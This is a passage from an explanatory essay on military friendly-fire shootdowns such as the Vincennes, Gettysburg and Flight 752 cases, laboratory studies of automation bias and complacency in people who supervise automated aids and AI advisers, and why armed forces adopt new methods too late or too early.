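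Before the inquiry was released, Time magazine reported, based on leaks, that it blamed the sailors and not Aegis. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Crowe said the mistakes did not amount to negligence and that Iran bore heavy responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. They disciplined nobody. A memorandum published with the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing* (1988) even includes an instruction to US Central Command, which ran operations in the region, to withdraw an administrative censure.

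Some critics of this explanation blamed the equipment's design. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show an aircraft's height, so a sailor had to read it as a number on a small display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Carlucci partly conceded the point by ordering changes to the displays, along with psychological testing for operators.

Other analysts point to the track numbers that ships use to refer to aircraft. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed the label to 4131 to match another ship's, and 4474 was later assigned to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have seen data for a descending aircraft. Nobody has proved that this misled the crew at the decisive moment, but it would explain the error better than stress alone.

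In Newsweek in 1992, the journalists John Barry and Roger Charles argued that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats and that the Navy had covered this up. Crowe denied a cover-up but accepted that the ship had been in Iranian waters. If Rogers sought the fight, he caused much of the pressure that the inquiry cited to excuse his crew.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the American frigate Sides, which was nearby and tracking the same aircraft, wrote in 1989 that the Vincennes had behaved too aggressively. He had correctly judged the aircraft no threat, because it was climbing and was not using a radar to aim weapons, and because even if it was an F-14, that type was not known for attacking ships. But when he heard that the cruiser meant to fire, he did not intervene, because he thought its better-equipped crew might have information that he lacked.

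In the Patriot cases, crews trusted a computer that was wrong, whereas on the Vincennes the computer's data were right and the crew introduced the error. A computer would arguably not have imagined a dive, but it might still have fired if it had orders to shoot any unidentified aircraft that came too close, because Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter by its radar track.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

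Thirty-six years later another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, mistook two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea for cruise missiles, fired at both and hit one. Both men in the jet that was hit ejected safely. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reconstructs the incident in detail.

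The Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier Harry S. Truman's group of ships, but it had been with the group for only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy had planned ten days of joint training before the deployment but cut it to two because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser returned to the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. Its crew took no part in planning the Truman's 21 December air strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and did not properly understand when or how the aircraft would return.

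The equipment that should have identified those aircraft was failing. Marine Corps Times reports that Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had broken down repeatedly over several weeks. The Houthis counter-attacked sooner than expected, so the Navy switched some of the strike aircraft to hunting drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called his superiors to object.

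As the jets returned, the cruiser's helicopter was landing, which forced the crew to reduce radar coverage. A radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift taking over in the combat information centre did not know the IFF was faulty. They thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

The system showed the two jets as "unknown", not as enemy missiles. The crew reasoned that, with every friendly aircraft landed and Houthi missiles in the air, an unidentified object flying towards the ships was probably a missile. The reasoning was sound, but the two jets had not landed. The screen could not correct this mistake because IFF and Link 16, which should have marked the jets as friendly, were not working. Investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that both were working.

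The Gettysburg fired its two missiles about a minute apart, at around 11:25 pm Greenwich time. The second jet's pilot switched on his afterburners and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him. The ship also tracked a third American jet but did not fire at it. Meanwhile the strike group's legal officer saw friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled a missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the strike group's battle watch captain, the officer on duty, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

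An order given a minute or two after that report would have come too late for the first jet and probably for the second. The lack of one mattered mostly for the third jet and any other aircraft still returning. The investigators nevertheless thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

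They were hardest on the cruiser's captain, finding that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy replaced him in January 2025, though The Washington Times describes this as the end of a normal two-year tour and the published report hides any punishment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's own summary, attributes the error more broadly to too little joint training and cohesion in the group, and to sailors on the cruiser who did not challenge their superiors firmly enough.

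The investigators found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to speak up forcefully. That is a good answer to the suspicion that they judged the captain in hindsight, a suspicion that also arises with the officer blamed for the second Patriot shootdown. But the captain was also working with equipment that the Navy had not kept in order. Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk his ships were carrying. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF fault it also reports. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF trouble was a software problem affecting the whole fleet, and that they had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis.

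Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the Gettysburg's crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This seems similar to the Patriot crews' trust in an alarm in 2003, except that the Gettysburg's crew took the absence of a friendly signal to mean that no friendly aircraft was there.

### Flight 752 and the losses of 2026

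The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is the clearest case of a crew firing with no one to consult. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq on the night of 7 to 8 January 2020 and expected retaliation, but it left its airspace open. Shortly after six in the morning, an Iranian air defence crew near Tehran fired two missiles at the Boeing 737, which had just taken off for Kyiv, and killed all 176 people on board.

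Iranian investigators said the crew had moved their launcher without realigning its radar, which was off by more than 100 degrees, so a plane climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator reported the target, but his message did not reach the command post. He had orders not to fire without approval, but he fired anyway. An Iranian commander said the operator had about ten seconds to decide. This account blames a few junior men, which suited Iran's leaders, and Canada and Ukraine rejected it as inadequate.

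The United States also lost aircraft to friendly fire in its 2026 war with Iran. Three F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the night of 1 March, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), which suggests missiles fired from the ground. But Naylor (2026) reported in *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot them down. According to Binnie (2026) in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, Iranian airmen later said that their raid with two old F-5 fighters had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious reason to boast.

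On 4 December an American F-16 went down after what the US military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot ejected safely. According to the Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026), the Pentagon will now use that phrase in place of "friendly fire". None of these accounts establishes whether automation played a part in any of the four losses, so they are not evidence that it did or didn't.

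### What an independent check requires

In the Patriot example with invented numbers, separate evidence such as a working radio link let the crew catch nine out of ten false alarms, so 0.4 got through instead of 4. That assumed the crew had such evidence for every alarm. If they have it only for a share *s* of alarms, and catch no errors without it, 4 × (1 − 0.9*s*) false alarms get through.

| Share of alarms with separate evidence | False alarms that get through |
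|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 3.64 |
| None | 4 |

If a force has separate evidence for 10 per cent of alarms, training its crews never to misjudge that evidence reduces the number of errors getting through only from 3.64 to 3.6. Having separate evidence for half of alarms reduces it to 2.2, with no improvement in skill. The formula also overstates how well people prevent errors, because it leaves out mistakes they add themselves, as the Vincennes crew did.

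Time and expectation affect how much a person can do with separate evidence. The Flight 752 operator apparently had only seconds. But Rogers had more than three minutes, and the Navy found that the Gettysburg's group had enough time, so time pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Extra minutes help only if the crew uses them to ask someone who can see more. A crew that expects an attack also treats ambiguous evidence, such as a missing signal or an unanswered radio call, as confirmation.

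Bode and Watts conclude more broadly that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision and left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They say strict training is necessary but cannot cure this. Their description fits Patriot well but the two cruisers less well, because the cruisers' crews were busy identifying targets themselves and talked each other into the wrong identification. People shot down the wrong aircraft long before computers, and a force that took automation away would still need IFF, radio links and practice with its neighbours.

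### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the computers of a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellite's sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

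Petrov too had reason to expect an attack. Relations with the United States were at their worst in years, and Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. But he had learned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so a warning of five made no sense to him. The crew of the Vincennes expected a fighter from Bandar Abbas and the Gettysburg's crew expected cruise missiles, and in each case a single contact was consistent with what they expected.

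He could also check the warning against Soviet ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites. They showed no missiles, although at first any real ones would still have been below their horizon. He knew the satellite system's weaknesses because he was an engineer who had worked on its operating instructions, and he thought the Soviet Union had rushed it into service. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, had learned to trust their system, and the Gettysburg's new watch did not know that part of its equipment was broken.

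His largest advantage was that he could wait at comparatively little risk. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, and the radars would show it well before then. If he was wrong, his country would lose some minutes of warning, which could have been very serious but would not by itself have left it unable to respond. Rogers thought he could lose his ship if he waited a few more seconds. He had in mind the frigate Stark, whose crew had failed to defend it against an Iraqi jet in May 1987. The jet's missiles killed 37 of the frigate's sailors.

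Petrov did not decide whether to fire, either. His job was to judge a warning and pass it up to people who would consult other sources. Russia later told the United Nations that no one could have launched a nuclear strike on the evidence of a single system. Russia has an interest in saying so, and if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, frightened leaders would still have been under great pressure.

Most of the detail in this story comes from Petrov, years afterwards, and he admitted he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. Another officer on the same shift might have followed the procedure and reported an attack. The bunker's design gave Petrov time, a second set of sensors and superiors to call, but he still had to guess.

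## What do experiments show about people who supervise automation?

A shootdown has so many causes that the case alone cannot show how much the machine's output swayed the crew. Experimenters can separate the causes by giving an automated aid to some people and not to others, and by controlling when it fails. They have found two problems. One is loss of vigilance, which psychologists also call complacency, where people stop watching a machine that is usually right. The other is automation bias, where people follow the machine when it is wrong (an error of commission) or miss what it does not flag (an error of omission).

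The two problems can occur together, but fixing one may not fix the other. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was watching the screen, so more alertness alone would not have saved the aircraft.

### The hardest work with the least practice

The argument that people make poor supervisors of automation is older than most of the experiments. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the ones they can't. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

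Taking over from automation is hard because skill fades without use. An operator who has only watched for months may be a beginner again when the machine fails, and handling a failure takes more skill than normal operation. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but a supervisor who must act at once doesn't have time to do this.

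Bainbridge thought monitoring automation was no easier. She cited research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. She also called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions as it makes them when the computer was installed because it decides better and faster than a person. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training, the opposite of the Army's approach with Patriot.

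Bainbridge reasoned from industrial experience and other people's studies rather than her own experiment. She knew that an alarm could be fitted for rare faults, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that her ironies remained.

### When people stop watching

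*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of the vigilance problem. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

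After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when people only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. This points to divided attention more than boredom as the cause, since busy people neglected the job that seemed to be taken care of. The sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

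The result is awkward for engineers, who try to build machines that perform consistently, and for air defence, where operators usually have to handle radio calls and other tracks while the computer works.

### When people follow the machine

The best-known test of automation bias dates from 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it to the aviation industry as a cause for alarm. Skitka, the psychologist who led the work, gives the figures in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

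Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid sometimes failed, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed 12 times: six times it announced nothing, and six times it gave a wrong instruction.

| Average number correct | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
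| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent.

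The aid still helped overall, adding about 11.2 correct responses on events where it worked and losing about 6.2 on events where it failed. A force should therefore want such an aid unless mistakes on events where it fails are more than 1.8 times as harmful as mistakes on the others (11.2 divided by 6.2). In air defence that ratio isn't fixed, because false alarms and missed missiles can both kill. The comparison is also slightly biased against the aid, because the students without one never received a wrong instruction and seem to have got full marks for those six events.

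Professionals make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that they were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there, much as the Vincennes crew reported a dive. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found both problems in experts as well as novices.

### Does knowing about AI help?

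Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by shape. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member", described as either an AI or a human analyst, then offered an identification that was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer.

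People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a little more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot judge it better. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

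This curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Switching to correct advice is not an error. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the 16 per cent depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had no real basis for their own answers.

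Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Across all of these rounds, including those with good advice, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

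Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested their adviser was. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 per cent after advice from one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent, and people who can see the right answer have less reason to defer. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The three years between the surveys and the cadets' stronger motivation could also have contributed.

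The experiment probably understates automation bias in the field, because every participant had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Patriot crew saw the computer's classification first. The design also could not measure errors of omission, such as the one the Gettysburg crew made when it saw no friendly signal.

### Rejecting good advice

People also err by ignoring a machine that is right. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch it to manual control.

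Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to take good advice. The figures probably exaggerate the problem. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and the adviser was an AI in four of every nine, so 236 cadets would have had about 524 easier rounds with an AI. The paper's count of 516 is close to that total, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a right answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected good advice. The results therefore cannot show whether cadets and civilians are equally reluctant to take good advice.

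Two other studies give better evidence of under-trust. MedPath's *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* summarises a 2024 trial in which access to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, did not significantly improve the diagnoses of 50 physicians, although the model alone may do better than physicians. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which each extra point of confidence people had in their own answer reduced the odds that they would accept contrary AI advice by 42 per cent.

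*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own ability turned down advice they should have taken. Warning a military crew against trusting the machine could therefore make some operators perform better and others worse.

### Fluent answers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested how wrong answers from a language model affect physicians' diagnoses. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, and this group scored significantly lower. According to a newsletter by Patel, the group averaged 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others, even though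 the suggestions contained errors in only three of the six cases.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment, participants without AI declined 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those who could ask an AI. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76.

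The researchers picked questions that the AI got wrong, so the drop in accuracy does not show how much accuracy would fall in ordinary use. The loss of doubt is more worrying for air defence, where "I don't know" means leaving a contact marked as unknown while somebody checks it.

### Which remedies work?

Simple remedies do little. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and some learned in training that they must check every instruction. None of this significantly reduced errors of either kind. The students missed about 31 per cent of unannounced events on average. If two people each missed that share independently, both would miss only about 10 per cent (0.31 × 0.31). The pairs did no better than individuals, so the second person was not an independent check. The co-pilots also had to solve arithmetic problems,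 which stood in for other duties and may have distracted them.

Students who were taught about automation bias itself, including both kinds of error, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both findings can be true if training reduces the bias but does not remove it.

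Accountability has a similarly mixed record. Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants ten cents for a correct answer and took ten cents for a wrong one. When they reminded participants of the stakes before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8 per cent of the time instead of 2, and got 16 per cent right instead of 11. Without AI or any stakes, people declined 32 per cent of the time and got 28 per cent right.

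Many designers hope that a machine which explains itself will get the right amount of trust. Most results are disappointing:

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy.
- In an experiment with about 200 people, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation changed neither their confidence (p = 0.652) nor how much they said they relied on the AI.
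- *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in the AI's answers without helping them tell right from wrong.

Explanations help under some conditions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question raised appropriate switching by 12 per cent. An air defence system might therefore help its crew by showing which measurement led it to classify an object as a missile, if the crew could check that measurement faster than they could identify the object from scratch.

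The usefulness of displaying a machine's confidence depends on whether that confidence is accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a medical study in which confidence scores improved diagnosis, but notes that modern neural networks are often confident when they are wrong.

A stricter approach makes people think before they can accept the output, for example by delaying the advice or requiring them to give their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* notes that in simple one-off decisions, such "cognitive forcing" has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three versions of it failed in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

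*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested 214 people reviewing an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The paper recommends the questions about assumptions because that group accepted the fewest faulty plans. However, its rate was significantly different only from the "what if" group's, not the control group's, and the effect was small (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). In one of the paper's statistical models, the assumptions group ranks last for accuracy, which contradicts the raw results and may be a coding mistake.

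Of these remedies, requiring people to form their own judgement before seeing the machine's has some of the best support. But it takes time, so it suits decisions about aircraft better than decisions about ballistic missiles.

### From the laboratory to combat

The machines in these experiments failed often. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and the cadets' adviser was wrong about half the time. Patriot's fatal errors in 2003 were far rarer, and no experimenter can keep volunteers at a screen long enough to reproduce that failure rate. If people become less watchful when a machine performs consistently, as Parasuraman and colleagues found, crews would probably catch a smaller share of rare failures than students catch of frequent ones.

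The laboratory tasks were also short and safe. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, and Marcoccia's participants risked ten cents a question. Money made those participants slightly more careful, but this doesn't show how a crew behaves when it expects to die in the next minute, or after weeks of broken sleep. Fear could make people check more carefully or accept the first answer on the screen, and the inquiry into the Vincennes blamed stress for the latter.

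These experiments also did not test the effect of rank. Cadets answered alone, and Skitka's pairs were students with no authority over each other. On the Gettysburg, sailors did not challenge their superiors firmly enough. But a more senior person could also catch a junior operator's mistake, so rank could either help or hurt.

Finally, experimenters usually tell participants that the machine can be wrong, but Patriot crews in 2003 had learned the opposite. Kahn and colleagues note that when procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with senior commanders, not the operator's psychology.

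## Why do armed forces change too late in some cases and too early in others?

Experiments on individuals help explain why an operator trusts a computer, but they cannot explain why an army keeps its horses or rebuilds its divisions around a weapon it has hardly tested, because institutions make those choices. Scholars of military innovation have mostly asked why institutions change too slowly, and much less often why they change too early.

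### Four theories of delay

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces dislike uncertainty and usually change their methods only when a foreign threat grows and civilian leaders push them. His theory fits the US Army's creation of the Armored Force in July 1940, weeks after Germany defeated France, although a general made that decision. It does not explain aircraft carriers well, because the US Navy developed them in the 1920s, when no war was close. Civilian intervention also sometimes hindered change, as when British politicians harmed naval aviation by giving it to the RAF and the US Congress slowed the cavalry's mechanization by barring it from owning tanks.

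Small Wars Journal contrasts Posen's view that change comes from the top with Stephen Rosen's emphasis on competition inside a service. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen argued that peacetime change succeeds when respected senior officers back a new way of fighting and open a path to promotion for younger officers who master it. Such change is slow because the younger officers need years to reach high rank. His best case is American carriers, because Moffett's bureau gave pilots such a path. The theory also fits the US Army, where tank officers had no branch of their own between 1920 and 1940. But Britain had a separate tank corps with its own careers and still produced badly balanced armoured brigades, which suggests that a promotion path helps a new method get adopted whether or not the method is good.

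Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) traces the cause to an organisation's culture, meaning the beliefs its members take for granted. Her main example is France, where politicians cut conscripts' service to one year in 1928. French officers believed that such soldiers could only defend, so they chose a defensive doctrine, although other armies thought short-service troops could attack. Her theory also fits well with British cavalry officers' attachment to their regiments and with Katzenbach's argument about prestige. Miller (2005), in *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, objects that it does not fit the United States, where the main parties held similar views of the army. Aircraft carriers are also hard to explain with her theory, because battleship admirals helped Moffett. Culture is also an easy explanation to reach for when a historian already knows what the officers chose.

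Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an innovation spreads to fewer countries when it costs more money and requires more reorganisation. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, and only three navies built strong carrier forces before 1941. Cost also explains why Poland kept its horses. The theory explains less well why some forces that could afford to change did not. Machine guns were cheap and needed no new kind of regiment, yet a British division had no more of them in 1914 than in 1899. Herr had the men for mechanized units but would not convert them.

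All four theories mostly treat change as an achievement to explain. In the next two cases, the US Army and Navy faced a frightening enemy and had political backing for new technology, ambitious officers and plenty of money by other countries' standards, and they changed quickly with poor results.

### An army organised for nuclear war

After the Korean War, President Dwight Eisenhower decided to rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which was cheaper than a large army. In December 1953, according to *The Challenge of Adaptation* (Davis, 2008), military planners proposed cutting the Army's budget from $13 billion to $10.2 billion and its size by almost 400,000 soldiers. Army leaders thought the strategy was wrong, and they also set out to show that soldiers could fight on a nuclear battlefield.

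The new "Pentomic" division took its name from the number five. It had five battle groups, each with five companies of five platoons. A battle group was larger than a battalion and smaller than a regiment, and it replaced both. General James Gavin, one of the main thinkers behind the change, wanted units small enough that the Army could withstand losing one to a single nuclear blast. An infantry division shrank from about 17,000 soldiers to 13,700.

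Bacevich (1986), in *The Pentomic Era*, describes how these divisions were supposed to fight. In attack, nuclear weapons would blow a hole in the enemy's front, and troops would drive through it in column. In defence, battle groups would hold separate "islands" three to five miles apart, so that one bomb could not destroy two of them. The enemy could move through the gaps and cut the roads, so aircraft would have to deliver supplies. But an airborne division had 37 helicopters, which all had short range and carried small loads, and the other divisions had fewer.

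The Army had tested an earlier division design for nuclear war in two divisions and in a large exercise in 1955, disliked the results, and dropped it in April 1956. That October its chief of staff, General Maxwell Taylor, presented the Pentomic design to Eisenhower. The 101st Airborne Division converted that autumn and others followed from 1957, though Taylor called the design interim, to be reviewed over five years. He had concluded from trials in Korea that better radios would let one commander direct five units, but in practice a division commander could have as many as 16 units reporting to him.

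The most publicised test of the tactics before the Army adopted the new division was Desert Rock VI, held in Nevada in 1955. A force of tanks and other armoured vehicles waited about 3,000 metres from a 30-kiloton nuclear explosion, began firing within half a minute of the blast, and advanced after eight minutes. But the Army had postponed the test three times for the right weather and had spent days positioning the vehicles. Before the explosion, the crews shut off their engines and radios and taped over their gun sights. The force left behind more than 100 wheeled vehicles that carried its supplies. At 890 metres from the centre of the blast, the commander turned away from his objective because radiation was rising. After a later test in the series, the Army admitted that its first priority had been "demonstrating the Army at its best".

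Exercises soon exposed more ordinary problems with the Pentomic division. *The evolution of American army doctrine* (Romjue, 1996) reports that experiments in California indicated that the division was vulnerable, that the Army could not keep it supplied, and that it could not fight a conventional war. The Army approved a replacement in April 1961 and finished converting its divisions by 1964. General Paul Freeman later called the Pentomic division "a mess", and other generals were just as harsh. Bacevich notes that most of them kept quiet until its architects had retired, so some of this criticism is hindsight. But officers were arguing openly in the Army's journals by 1959. One of them, Colonel Arthur Collins, doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, and complained that the Army discussed how nuclear weapons could help it but seldom how they could harm it.

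Bacevich blames the Army's anxiety about its own survival. Davis is more forgiving. Eisenhower had repeatedly asked for smaller divisions and expected any war with the Soviet Union to be nuclear, and the Army had no realistic way to rehearse one. That is a good defence of preparing for nuclear war but a weaker defence of the division, because the Army could have discovered the division's shortage of supplies and overloaded commanders without rehearsing a nuclear war.

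The same army was late with conventional equipment. In the 1957 budget year, missiles and nuclear weapons took more than 43 per cent of its research and development money, while new vehicles took 4.5 per cent, artillery 4.3 per cent and aircraft 4 per cent. The Army believed that foot soldiers needed armoured carriers to survive on a nuclear battlefield, yet its new carrier, the M113, spent most of the decade in development. Gavin told Congress in 1957 that the Army had cut back on a new family of tanks to pay for ballistic missiles. Its haste to adopt missiles and nuclear weapons therefore caused some of the lag in conventional equipment. Kuo warns about this pattern, in which a force underfunds proven capabilities to pay for unproven ones.

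### A fighter without a gun

The F-4 Phantom entered service with the US Navy around 1960, and the Air Force soon bought it too. The Aviation Geek Club's *A Memorable Day* explains that the Phantom's main job was to stop long-range Soviet strike aircraft, and that it was the Navy's first jet fighter with no built-in gun. Instead, it carried Sparrow missiles, which steer towards radar waves that the fighter bounces off the target, and Sidewinder missiles, which steer towards the target's heat.

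Over North Vietnam from 1965, the F-4's opponents were small, agile MiG fighters, often at low altitude. American pilots also usually had to identify an aircraft by eye before firing, which wasted most of Sparrow's range. According to CSBA's *Why America’s Mighty Military Doesn’t Always Dominate the Battlefield*, an article from a Washington defence think tank, the missiles did badly throughout the war:

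| Period | Sidewinder hits | Sparrow hits |
|---|---|---|
| Early campaign (Rolling Thunder) | 29 of 187 (16%) | 27 of 340 (8%) |
| Late campaigns (Linebacker I and II) | 19% | 11% |
| Gulf War, 1991 (newer versions) | 67% | 51% |

Judging by the 1991 figures, the Navy seems to have correctly predicted where air combat was heading but expected the missiles to be ready too soon.

War on the Rocks reports that Americans shot down about two aircraft for each one they lost in air combat over Vietnam up to September 1968, compared with ten to one in the Korean War, though later historians have cut the Korean figure considerably. In July 1968 the Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out what was wrong. His team's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (Naval Air Systems Command, 1969), usually called the Ault report, estimated that a pilot would score about one kill for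 every ten attempts to fire. The team had hoped to find a few decisive faults but instead described "a virtual jungle of problems".

The team estimated how often each stage of a Sparrow shot worked under three sets of conditions. A shot succeeds only if every stage works, so the last figure in each column is the product of the first four.

| Stage | Newly made missiles | Fleet firings in the United States | Combat |
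|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter's missile control system and missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Rocket motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew does its part correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuse works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole shot succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

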